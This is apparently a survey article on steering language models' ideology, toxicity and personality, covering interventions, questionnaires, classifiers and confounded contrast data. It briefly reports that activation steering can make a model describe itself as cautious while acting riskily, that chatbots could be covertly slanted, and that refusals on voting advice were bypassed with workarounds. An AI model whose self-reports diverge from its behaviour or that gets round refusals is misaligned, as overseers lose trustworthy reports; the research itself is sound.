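# Steering the ideology, toxicity and personality of language models

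## What it means to steer a model along an axis

A large language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and then usually on examples and ratings of good answers. This training gives the model a default manner that is mostly polite, mostly even-tempered and, on political questionnaires, usually somewhat left-leaning. Steering means deliberately shifting that manner along a scale of behaviour, called an axis, whose two ends are called poles. Ideology, toxicity and personality are three kinds of axis, which researchers have mostly studied separately, using different tests and data for each.

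On the ideology axis, a user might ask whether the government should raise income tax on high earners. A model steered to the left pole answers yes, because the money pays for schools and hospitals and narrows the gap between rich and poor. Steered to the right pole, the same model answers that higher rates penalise work and investment. On the toxicity axis, a user might call the model a useless piece of junk. A civil model apologises for whatever went wrong and asks what the user needed, while a toxic one returns the insult and adds a remark about the user's intelligence. On the personality axis, a user might ask how the model would reply to an invitation to a party full of strangers. An extraverted model accepts at once and asks who else is coming, while an introverted one thanks the host and suggests coffee some other day.

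These axes differ in structure. Politics has at least two dimensions. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates an economic scale, which runs from redistribution and regulation on the left to free markets on the right, from a social scale, which runs from individual rights (libertarian) to state control and law and order (authoritarian). *Worldviews and Values as Bases for Political Orientations* (Dimdins, Montgomery and Sandgren, 2023) found a correlation of only 0.27 between where 1,294 Swedes placed themselves on an economic scale and on a social scale. Personality has five dimensions in the most common model, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The party question concerns just one of them. Toxicity looks simpler, but its civil end is mostly the absence of abuse, whereas left-wing and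 right-wing answers each have content of their own.

People steer models for different and sometimes opposed reasons. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, name bias correction, safety enforcement and customisation. For example, a developer may want neutral answers about elections, a platform may want no abuse in its chat window, and a user may want a livelier or quieter assistant. Social scientists also use steering to simulate the opinions of many kinds of people. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that giving models invented personas changed the political orientation they expressed, and that larger models covered a wider range of positions. Somebody could also use the same techniques to make a popular chatbot lean one way without telling its users, and Yuan and colleagues warn of ideological manipulation in their ethics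 statement.

### How values connect ideology and personality

Psychologists tie both ideology and personality to values, so steering a model along one axis may well shift it along another. The most widely used account of values, Shalom Schwartz's, lists ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to occur in the same person and opposite values conflict, as self-direction does with conformity. The circle has two broad dimensions, one running from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence) and the other from conservation (tradition, conformity, security) to openness to change. In the Swedish survey, conservation was the main predictor of social conservatism, and self-transcendence was the main predictor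 of a left-wing economic position. Dimdins and colleagues report a multiple correlation of 0.55 for each political scale, which leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed moral foundations theory, which starts from intuitions about right and wrong and has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes liberals as giving most weight to care and fairness, the "individualizing" foundations, and conservatives as weighing all five more equally, including the other three, the "binding" foundations. In *Moral foundations and political orientation* (2021), Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues pooled 89 samples with 33,804 participants and confirmed the basic difference. They also found that the difference varies between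 countries and between Black and White respondents, and that data from the best-known website for moral foundations tests appear to inflate it.

Values are less closely tied to personality. A trait is how someone tends to behave and a value is something they want, so a person can prize creativity without being creative. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* combined 60 studies and found two strong links among the fifty possible pairs of traits and values: agreeableness with benevolence (0.61) and openness with self-direction (0.52). Emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, had no reliable link with any value. More open people also scored lower on tradition, conformity and security. This fits a finding reviewed in *Twitter Language Use Reflects Psychological Differences between Democrats and Republicans* that liberals score higher on openness and conservatives on conscientiousness.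 Someone who makes a model more "open" should therefore check whether its politics have also changed.

Models reproduce some of this structure. Yuan and colleagues gave 12 models a moral questionnaire with the answers already filled in, so that each model appeared to endorse or reject a single foundation. They then gave the models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, whose two scales each run from −10 to 10. Endorsing care, compared with rejecting it, moved the average model 5.8 points to the economic left and 3.7 points towards the libertarian end. Endorsing authority moved it 2.9 points to the right and 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end. Schwartz's values also shifted the scores, with power producing a shift of 6.2 points to the right. The models agreed on the direction much more closely for authority than for care.

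Steering a model through its internals gave a more mixed result. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from authority to care inside 14 models and pushed the models along it. Across six Schwartz measures, the answers moved as the theory predicts in 76% of cases. On a single question about being liberal or conservative, only 4 of the 14 models moved in the predicted direction, fewer than the seven expected by chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the noise of a single item and to training that discourages models from taking political sides. Such training cannot fully explain the result, because the untuned versions of Llama 3.1, which never had it, also failed on that question. The choice of test may matter as much as the steering method, since one self-description is a much cruder measure than 62 propositions.

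### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes their parts. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

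Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains many attention heads working side by side. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies information from the relevant ones into the current token's stream. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network) then works on each token alone: it expands the vector, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to size. With $x^l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, and leaving out a normalisation step,

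$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attention}^l(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The weights are the numbers in the matrices that these blocks multiply by. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, including the residual stream, so they differ from text to text. Activations are a convenient target because each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, as the plus signs in the formula show. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 is therefore still part of the sum that later layers take as input.

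### Three places to intervene

People can change a model's output by changing the prompt (the text that goes in), the activations or the weights. Ostermann and colleagues reserve "steering" for changes to activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite, also includes prompting and two kinds of weight training among its steering methods. This broader sense is more useful for comparing how methods affect behaviour.

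| Place | Cost | Permanence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Almost nothing to set up, but the instruction takes up room in the model's context | Lasts while the instruction stays in the context | The ability to send the model text |
| Activations | Usually a set of example texts for each pole; the simplest methods need no training | Lasts while the operator leaves the intervention switched on | A copy of the model whose internals the operator can alter as it runs |
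| Weights | From modest, for methods that train a small add-on, to very high for retraining the whole model | Lasts until someone restores the old weights or removes the add-on | The weights themselves, or a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service |

Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing weights for global, lasting changes in behaviour, prompting for quick and exploratory work, and editing activations for temporary or context-dependent changes. They base their ratings on earlier studies, and note that prompting is sensitive to phrasing and that retraining can unintentionally damage other abilities. Their criteria don't include access to the model, which often determines which methods researchers can use. Yuan and colleagues only had to send text, so they could include three commercial OpenAI models in their experiment. Yu and colleagues had to write into the residual stream, so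 they worked entirely with models whose weights are public.

### Three meanings of "one procedure for every axis"

An axis-specific method, such as a detoxifier tuned on insults, has data, an algorithm or settings that its designers chose for one axis. An axis-independent procedure is a fixed series of steps that works on any axis. Researchers have built at least three kinds of axis-independent procedure, which differ in how much work each new axis still requires.

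The most modest way to extend steering to a new axis is to use the same algorithm with new hand-made data. Yu and colleagues did this for the moral foundations, using short scenarios labeled by foundation. They averaged the model's activations over the scenarios for one foundation and subtracted the average over a contrasting set to get a steering vector. The calculation is the same for any axis, but somebody has to collect and label scenarios for each one, and the resulting vectors can differ in effect. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model tuned to follow instructions, Yu and colleagues found that one unit of steering strength raised the care score by 0.239 points and the authority score by only 0.041. They chose the layer separately for each foundation, so the data were not the only thing that changed.

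A second method uses the same algorithm but generates the data from a description of the trait. *PERSONA* (2026) applies such a pipeline, published by Chen and colleagues in 2025, to both poles of each Big Five trait. A strong language model takes a description of a trait, such as introversion, and writes five pairs of instructions that bring out or suppress it, forty questions likely to reveal it, and a scoring guide for an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers, here from 0 to 100). The steering vector is again a difference between two averages. Half of the questions are used to build the vector and half to check it. This removes most of the manual labour, but the training texts and the scoring guide now come from the same description. If the description of "right-wing" is a caricature, the vector will push the model towards the caricature and the judge will score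 the result highly.

In the most ambitious version, developers train a single editor to turn a description into an intervention. The editor is a second network, often a hypernetwork (a network that outputs a vector or a set of weights for another network), trained on thousands of descriptions. A new axis then requires only a sentence, with no new data or training. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) built an editor that produces steering vectors. *Parametric Skills* (2026) uses a hypernetwork that takes a text as input and, in a single pass, produces a small add-on to the model's weight matrices, but it does this for skills rather than traits or opinions.

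The main test of an editor is how well it handles descriptions outside its training set, and the evidence on this has changed quickly. Sun and colleagues reported that their editor, HyperSteer, performed about as well as prompting. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report scores for a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B. The scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how clearly the concept shows, how well the answer follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. HyperSteer scored 0.742 on concepts from its training set, against 0.731 for prompting, but only 0.608 on new concepts, against 0.762 for prompting. Jin and colleagues' own editor, FLAS, moves the activations in three small steps, recomputing the direction at each step and for each token. It scored 1.015 on new concepts, using the same strength setting for all of them. On the 9-billion-parameter version of the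 model, its lead over prompting was small, 1.113 to 1.091.

FLAS outperformed prompting only once its training set reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and the best version used 16,000. The score also measures something narrower than a position on an axis. A judge can give a high mark for the concept "free markets" to an answer that argues against them, so a high mark does not establish that the model has moved to the right on the tax question.

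## Measuring ideology, toxicity and personality

To show that steering has changed a model's ideology, toxicity or personality, a researcher must score the model before and after. The researcher can give the model a fixed-answer questionnaire, usually one written for people, or let it write freely and have a person or a program score the text. Studies of ideology and personality use both methods. Toxicity studies nearly always score text, because a model that describes itself as polite can still produce insults.

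### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test, which Yuan and colleagues used in their experiment on moral foundations, has four possible answers to each proposition, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Its owners do not publish the scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and fitting a linear model to the scores it returned. Each answer adds a fixed amount to at most one scale. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic scale, 43 towards the social scale and one towards neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47.

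Under this scoring, random answers have an expected score of zero on both scales, the same as a committed centrist's. Scores from random answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic scale and 1.2 on the social scale, so a gap of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. A model that ignores the questions and always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic scale and 4.36 towards the authoritarian end of the social scale.

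Debevc and colleagues designed their own test to address these problems. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, each under 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer labels, option order and other details. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the four answers, and reversed the answers and their labels in turn so that a preference for a position or a letter would cancel out. Most models scored as left-wing and libertarian. Changing the language alone often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

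The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre whatever political persona it received. Debevc and colleagues checked whether this was real centrism by counting how many of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction. Half did, which is what guessing would produce. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, about 70% did. A steering method that brings a model's score to zero may therefore only have stopped the model from responding to the content of the questions. An instruction to be centrist can also succeed mostly by making the model express much the same opinions more mildly. In the largest Gemma, it cut the share of "strongly" answers on economic questions from 61% to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

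The 8values test is a free online alternative, which researchers have used to audit models under persona prompts. It has 70 statements and four scales: equality versus markets, nation versus globe, liberty versus authority, and tradition versus progress. Its code is public, so researchers don't have to reconstruct the scoring. The extra scales show whether a model steered "to the right" has become more free-market, more nationalist or more traditional. But the test is still an agree-or-disagree questionnaire, so wording, language and option order can affect its results in the same way. It also has a neutral option, so a model can easily score as centrist by answering neutrally.

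### Placing models among legislators and voters

A questionnaire's zero point may not match the centre of any real electorate, and the Political Compass dates from 2001. Political scientists instead infer politicians' positions from how they vote. In roll-call scaling, each legislator has a point in a space of one or two dimensions, and each bill has two points, one for passing and one for failing. A legislator is more likely to vote for the nearer outcome. A program such as W-NOMINATE searches for the positions that best fit all the votes at once.

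Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured the ideology of 43 models. They told each model to vote on 1,221 bills as if it were a member of the US House of Representatives, then estimated its ideological position from its votes together with those of 1,327 real legislators. They also had the models decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters, and used related statistical methods to estimate their positions from the results.

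The models' measured ideology depended heavily on the comparison group. Compared with legislators, the models mostly fell between the two parties on the main dimension. Compared with the justices, all of them were to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The models' rankings relative to each other also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted on bills and among the most liberal when it answered as a voter. Since the role, the questions and the scale all changed together, it is hard to say which caused the reversal.

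Repeating a prompt exactly gave nearly the same answers, with median agreement above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the voter prompt, however, agreement with the original answers averaged only about 0.7. They had set the models' temperature to zero, so the models always gave the most probable answer. Debevc and colleagues found that this setting can make a model look more stable than it is. If two answers are almost equally likely, the model gives the same one every time, but a small change in wording can switch it to the other. In an extreme case, the untuned version of Mistral Nemo chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first, for every policy.

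A single score can also hide large differences between topics. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Aldahoul and colleagues also measure inconsistency by coding each answer as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and taking the variance, which averages 0.60 for models and has a median of 0.79 for voters. This is weaker evidence than the topic scores because, with only those two values, the variance is one minus the square of the mean and so depends only on how lopsided the answers are. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of them fall on one side.

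### Forced choices and open answers

All of these methods make the model pick an option, which users seldom do. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo used developer APIs to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). *Grok обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps declined to answer, although the professor leading the study later got similar recommendations from them with simple workarounds.

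A forced choice shows which way a model leans and how reliably, but little about how strongly. A model with a slight preference for one party, applied in every race, would produce the same 97% as one with a strong preference. Scores also shifted systematically when Debevc and colleagues let models write a free answer before choosing an option.

The alternative is to score ordinary answers. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a field audit that Princeton researchers ran just before the midterms with 160 ChatGPT users in five states. Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Asking twice in each setting lets the researchers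 separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between runs, and using two companies' judges makes it less likely that one judge's slant decides the result.

OpenAI also chose free text. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published that October, the company argues that multiple-choice tests cover too little of what people do with a chatbot, and it defines political bias by five kinds of behaviour:

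- dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds;
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side selectively when the user has not asked for that;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI's test of political bias has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from an emotionally charged liberal wording to an emotionally charged conservative one. The GPT-5 thinking model grades the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed any sign of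 bias.

OpenAI uses one of its own models to grade its models, including the grader itself, against the company's own rules. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out that the company does not specify who wrote the questions. There is also disagreement about the concept itself. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it presupposes a neutral point, which nobody has defined well, and they measure patterns of expressed positions instead. A practical drawback of OpenAI's score for steering is that a left-wing tirade and a right-wing tirade can both score 0.9, so the test can show that steering made a model more slanted but not in which direction.

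### Toxicity classifiers and prompt sets

Researchers usually measure toxicity with a classifier, a smaller model trained on comments that people have labelled. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The two best-known classifiers are Detoxify, which anyone can download and run, and Perspective, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective's main categories are toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat.

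The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of classifier. RealToxicityPrompts, from 2020, contains about 100,000 sentence openings taken from web pages. The model typically continues each opening 25 times. Researchers report the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts that produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. This suits models that simply continue text, but a chat model with safety training may pass easily, and people rarely try to provoke one with half a sentence. Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), from 2024, uses about 2,500 prompts filtered from real conversations with chatbots, including many worded to get around safety training. TET is therefore a better test of whether a detoxified model stays civil under pressure.

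Classifiers make systematic errors. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) warn that Perspective is sensitive to identity terms, dialect and context, so it can give a high toxicity score to harmless text that mentions a minority. Evaluation can also be circular. If a steering method uses a classifier to choose its words, the same classifier will naturally rate the result well. Diaconescu and colleagues therefore used Detoxify inside the methods that needed a classifier and kept Perspective for the evaluation. This precaution is sensible but incomplete. Detoxify's developers trained it on comment data released by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective, and the two classifiers probably share some errors.

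### Who decides what is toxic

People do not agree on which texts are toxic, so any single score averages over real differences. Diaconescu and colleagues tried to measure those differences with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For user $u$ and toxicity category $c$, they define sensitivity as

$$s_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_r d_{u,r}\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r d_{u,r}}, \qquad d_{u,r} = 1 - \frac{\rho_{u,r}}{100},$$

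where $\rho_{u,r}$ is the user's rating of response $r$ and $\tau_c(r)$ is its Perspective score. This is the average toxicity of the responses the user saw, with disliked responses counting for more. The profiles varied widely between users, with some reaching higher values for insults and others for threats or profanity.

The formula is a rough proxy. Two people with the same dislikes will get different sensitivities if one of them saw nastier responses. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that exposure and classifier bias may account for part of the profiles, and they did not ask users directly what they found toxic.

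They then tried seven ways of adapting Llama 3.1 8B to each user without retraining it, on 200 prompts. They measured how closely the Perspective scores of the model's responses matched those of the response the user had liked best. All seven reduced the average error, by 28% to 47%. The best one put a safety instruction and some examples before the prompt, but its improvements were barely more concentrated on each user's sensitive categories than chance would predict. It mostly made the model milder for everybody. A method that rewrote the user's prompt helped on average but made the match worse for mixed-race users.

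A model's judgement of toxicity also varies with the politics of its persona. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models take the Political Compass Test under each of 200,000 invented personas. They then selected 400 personas per model from the extremes and had the models classify hateful content under them. Overall accuracy hardly changed; for Llama 3.1 70B it was 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% with one. But in a set of 10,000 texts, this model caught 83.5% of the hate speech under libertarian-left personas and 73.8% under authoritarian-right ones. The left-wing personas also produced more false alarms, which is why accuracy barely differed.

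The effect was larger for attacks on political groups. Civelli and colleagues used 688 such Reddit posts, all of which the dataset's compilers had labelled hateful. With left-wing personas, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 70% of the attacks on liberals and 63% of the attacks on right-wingers. With right-wing personas, it flagged 51% and 76%, respectively. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same partisan pattern. The 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged more posts under left-wing personas, whoever the target was.

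In a similar experiment, Debevc and colleagues describe the effect of personas on hate-speech detection as modest compared with the effects of model size and the targeted group. The two findings are compatible, since the partisan gap in Civelli and colleagues' data is largest for posts about politics. If a researcher steers a model to the right and then uses it to grade toxicity, the scores could change even if the texts stay the same. The judge should therefore be a separate, unsteered model.

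### Personality questionnaires and actual behaviour

The usual instruments for personality also come from psychology. The BFI-44 has 44 short statements about the Big Five traits, which people rate from 1 to 5, and a trait's score is the average rating of its items. HEXACO questionnaires measure six traits. They divide agreeableness and emotional stability somewhat differently from the Big Five and add honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, greed and willingness to manipulate others. This last trait makes HEXACO attractive to anyone worried about a deceptive model, though such a model could claim to be honest. Researchers can also have an LLM judge score free text for a trait, as in the PERSONA pipeline. This measures how the model comes across rather than how it describes itself.

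Models' self-descriptions can look coherent but conflict with their behaviour. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "emotional" and "logical", with a fresh prompt for each pair. They compared the results with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The commercial models most resembled helpful artificial beings, such as Data from *Star Trek* and Janet from *The Good Place*. But models that rate themselves as precise invent facts, and models that rate themselves as kind flatter their users. Prama and colleagues conclude that the self-ratings come from the same training as the models' other behaviour and should not be treated as neutral measurements.

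Comparisons like this leave open whether a questionnaire and a task put the model in different internal states. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) by adding the same steering vector, at the same strength, while a model answered questionnaires and while it made decisions. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questionnaires were the BFI-44, scored for the personality profile associated with risk-taking in people, and DOSPERT, which has direct questions about willingness to take risks. In one task the model chose how many cards to turn over, and in the other it chose how many times to pump up a balloon. Going further increased both the reward and the risk of losing it.

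Kocielnik and colleagues built the vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups by the source of the contrast. They measured each effect in units of the spread that random vectors produce, and required it to exceed 3.5 units in the intended direction.

| Source of the steering vector | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on the BFI |
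| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and personality profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report tests but in none of the 40 behavioural tests. Vectors from the model's own choices passed in all 16 behavioural tests but kept only 7% of their effect on the other task, so they hardly represent a general appetite for risk. Only the task instructions seemed to affect both self-report and behaviour. One instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, which could push a model towards large numbers whether or not they are risky. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the components for such surface cues, 32% of the behavioural effect remained.

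Adding a vector for behaviour to a vector for self-report moved the model's behaviour and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report vector before adding it moved them in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Somebody with access to the activations could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks.

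The study covers one trait and only single decisions, measured by the probabilities of the possible answers, so results might differ on longer tasks. Still, its findings count against evaluating personality steering by questionnaire. The description-based methods that failed to change behaviour included a version of the pipeline by Chen and colleagues that PERSONA uses. A vector from this pipeline may well make a model's prose sound bolder, and ratings of its text would reflect that. Testing whether the model also makes bolder decisions requires a task with decisions in it.

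### Measuring what the model should keep

Steering can damage a model in ways that ideology, toxicity and personality scores don't show, so researchers also measure utility. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. GSM8K contains about 8,500 school-level maths word problems, most of which take several steps. A model's scores on the two tests can diverge, because one mistake in a GSM8K solution can make all the later steps wrong, while an MMLU answer may be a single letter.

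For fluency, the standard measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The scoring model should be unsteered, since a model damaged by steering may assign high probability to its own nonsense. Even then, text that keeps repeating one phrase can get a very low perplexity, which counts as an excellent score. Many researchers therefore add judged coherence, an LLM judge's rating of whether the answer makes sense and its parts fit together.

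These measures rank steering methods differently. In Diaconescu and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, the instruction with examples matched users' toxicity profiles best and had low perplexity, but it also had the lowest MMLU accuracy. Contrasting a civil and a toxic version of the prompt at each token gave the lowest perplexity and kept the most knowledge, but cut the toxicity error by only 29%.

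## Building the contrast data for each axis

Most methods that alter activations, and many that edit weights, start from contrast data, which consists of two sets of texts, one for each pole of the axis. A steering vector is usually the average activation for one set minus the average for the other, so it can include differences the researcher doesn't want. If the right-leaning texts are also longer, ruder or about different subjects than the left-leaning ones, the vector will partly reflect these confounds as well as ideology.

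### How a confound gets into the vector

As an invented example, suppose a researcher collects 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning posts about tax. Of the right-leaning posts, 70% are angry; of the left-leaning ones, 20% are. Suppose also that politics and anger affect the activations separately, so that going from left to right adds a vector $u$ and going from calm to angry adds a vector $g$. The steering vector is then

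$$v = \text{mean}_{\text{right}} - \text{mean}_{\text{left}} = u + (0.7 - 0.2)\,g = u + 0.5\,g.$$

Adding $2v$ to the model's activations adds twice the difference between a right-wing post and a left-wing one, plus the difference between an angry post and a calm one. Subtracting $2v$ makes the model left-wing and calmer. A toxicity classifier would then rate the right-steered model as more abusive, and the researcher might conclude that the model links conservatism with abuse, when the link came from the choice of posts. If anger moves the activations three times as far as politics does, which is possible because swearing and exclamation marks are easy to detect, $v$ is mostly an anger vector.

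Collecting more posts reduces random noise in the averages but doesn't change the 0.5. Testing the vector on held-out posts from the same source doesn't reveal the confound, because anger predicts politics there too. A better test uses calm right-wing posts and angry left-wing ones, which a badly confounded vector will tend to misclassify. The usual fix is to balance the sets. If 20% of the posts on each side are angry, the anger terms cancel. Some steering methods, such as LocUS, are meant to handle confounds that remain.

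### Politics: matched statements

The standard way to control for topic is to write texts in pairs. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) introduced TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them because existing collections, such as the propositions of the Political Compass Test, were far too small. The pairs were originally meant to test for political bias in reward models, which score answers during training, but the format also suits steering.

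An invented pair in this format would be "The government should guarantee healthcare for everyone" and "People should be free to buy whatever health insurance suits them". Both are about healthcare, so the topic largely cancels out. But the second sentence is also longer and appeals to freedom. If many pairs differ in the same way, the vector will include those differences too.

The labels "left" and "right" can themselves confound the data. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, cite France's National Front, which is usually called far right but supported left-leaning economic policies. They therefore split politics into the four scales of the 8values test and collected separate data for each.

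| Dimension | Left concept, with sample terms | Right concept, with sample terms | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality: progressive tax, regulation, redistribution | Market: flat tax, deregulation, wealth accumulation | Jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe: world government, immigration, diplomacy | Nation: sovereignty, border control, military strength | World news, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
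| Civil | Liberty: autonomy, free expression, checks and balances | Authority: centralisation, regulation, censorship | Civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress: reason, science, technology | Tradition: religion, morality, the status quo | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues |

Hu and colleagues took 970 headlines from AllSides, a US website that compares news coverage across the political spectrum. They told GPT-4o to pretend to be a left-leaning or right-leaning assistant that supports a particular concept, and to comment on each headline. This produced about 10,000 statements. Two of them, written in much the same style, respond to a headline about stocks soaring while people's outlook remained bleak. The left-leaning comment says that growth has not reached ordinary workers and calls for "stronger government intervention". The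 right-leaning one blames "excessive government intervention" and high taxes, and suggests a flat tax.

Other pairs are less well balanced because the left-leaning comment disapproves of the news and the right-leaning one approves. On a deal between two US agencies to locate unauthorised immigrants, the left-leaning comment begins "It's concerning" and the right-leaning one calls the deal "a necessary step". A pair about Iowa removing gender identity from its civil rights code follows the same pattern. If most headlines in a dimension report conservative policies, which depends on who was in power when the news came out, the left vector will contain some general disapproval and the right vector some approval. Guns are a different problem because the scheme puts them on the civil scale, where liberty is the left pole, but in the United States it is mainly the right that defends the liberty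 to own guns.

#### Testing for confounded concepts

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model's representations of political concepts overlapped. They computed a vector for each of the eight concepts at every layer and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Concepts from different political dimensions should have a similarity near 0.

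At layer 8 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, economic equality, a left-wing concept, and civil authority, a right-wing one, had a similarity of 0.85. Anyone steering the model towards equality at that layer would also push it strongly towards authority. By layer 28 the similarity had fallen to −0.17. (These vectors came from a method that takes the main direction of variation among the pairs' differences, in place of the average difference.)

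Hu and colleagues present this as evidence that their four-way data disentangle the concepts. But both figures come from the same data, so they show instead that later layers separate the concepts better than early ones. Some of the early overlap could come from shared vocabulary, since "regulation" appears in their lists for both equality and authority, and early layers tend to stay closer to the words themselves. Whatever the cause, data that separate the concepts well can still produce vectors that mix them at some layers.

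Hu and colleagues' comparison with a single left-right axis is better evidence for splitting the data. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict political leaning from the activations. A probe trained only on "left" and "right" also did fairly well on held-out statements from their own dataset. Its accuracy dropped on statements from the 8values questionnaire and an AllSides bias survey, while the four separate probes stayed accurate. A confounded direction would fail in this way. However, the new statements were not fully independent of the training data, because the terms that defined the four dimensions also came from 8values.

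A probe that detects a political leaning may not be able to change it. Hu and colleagues found that models were hard to steer with their vectors on some topics, such as healthcare. They suspect the cause is the headlines, which are mainly about the United States, where private healthcare plays a much larger role than in many European countries. Steering a model for another country would probably require different news.

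### Toxicity: labelled comments

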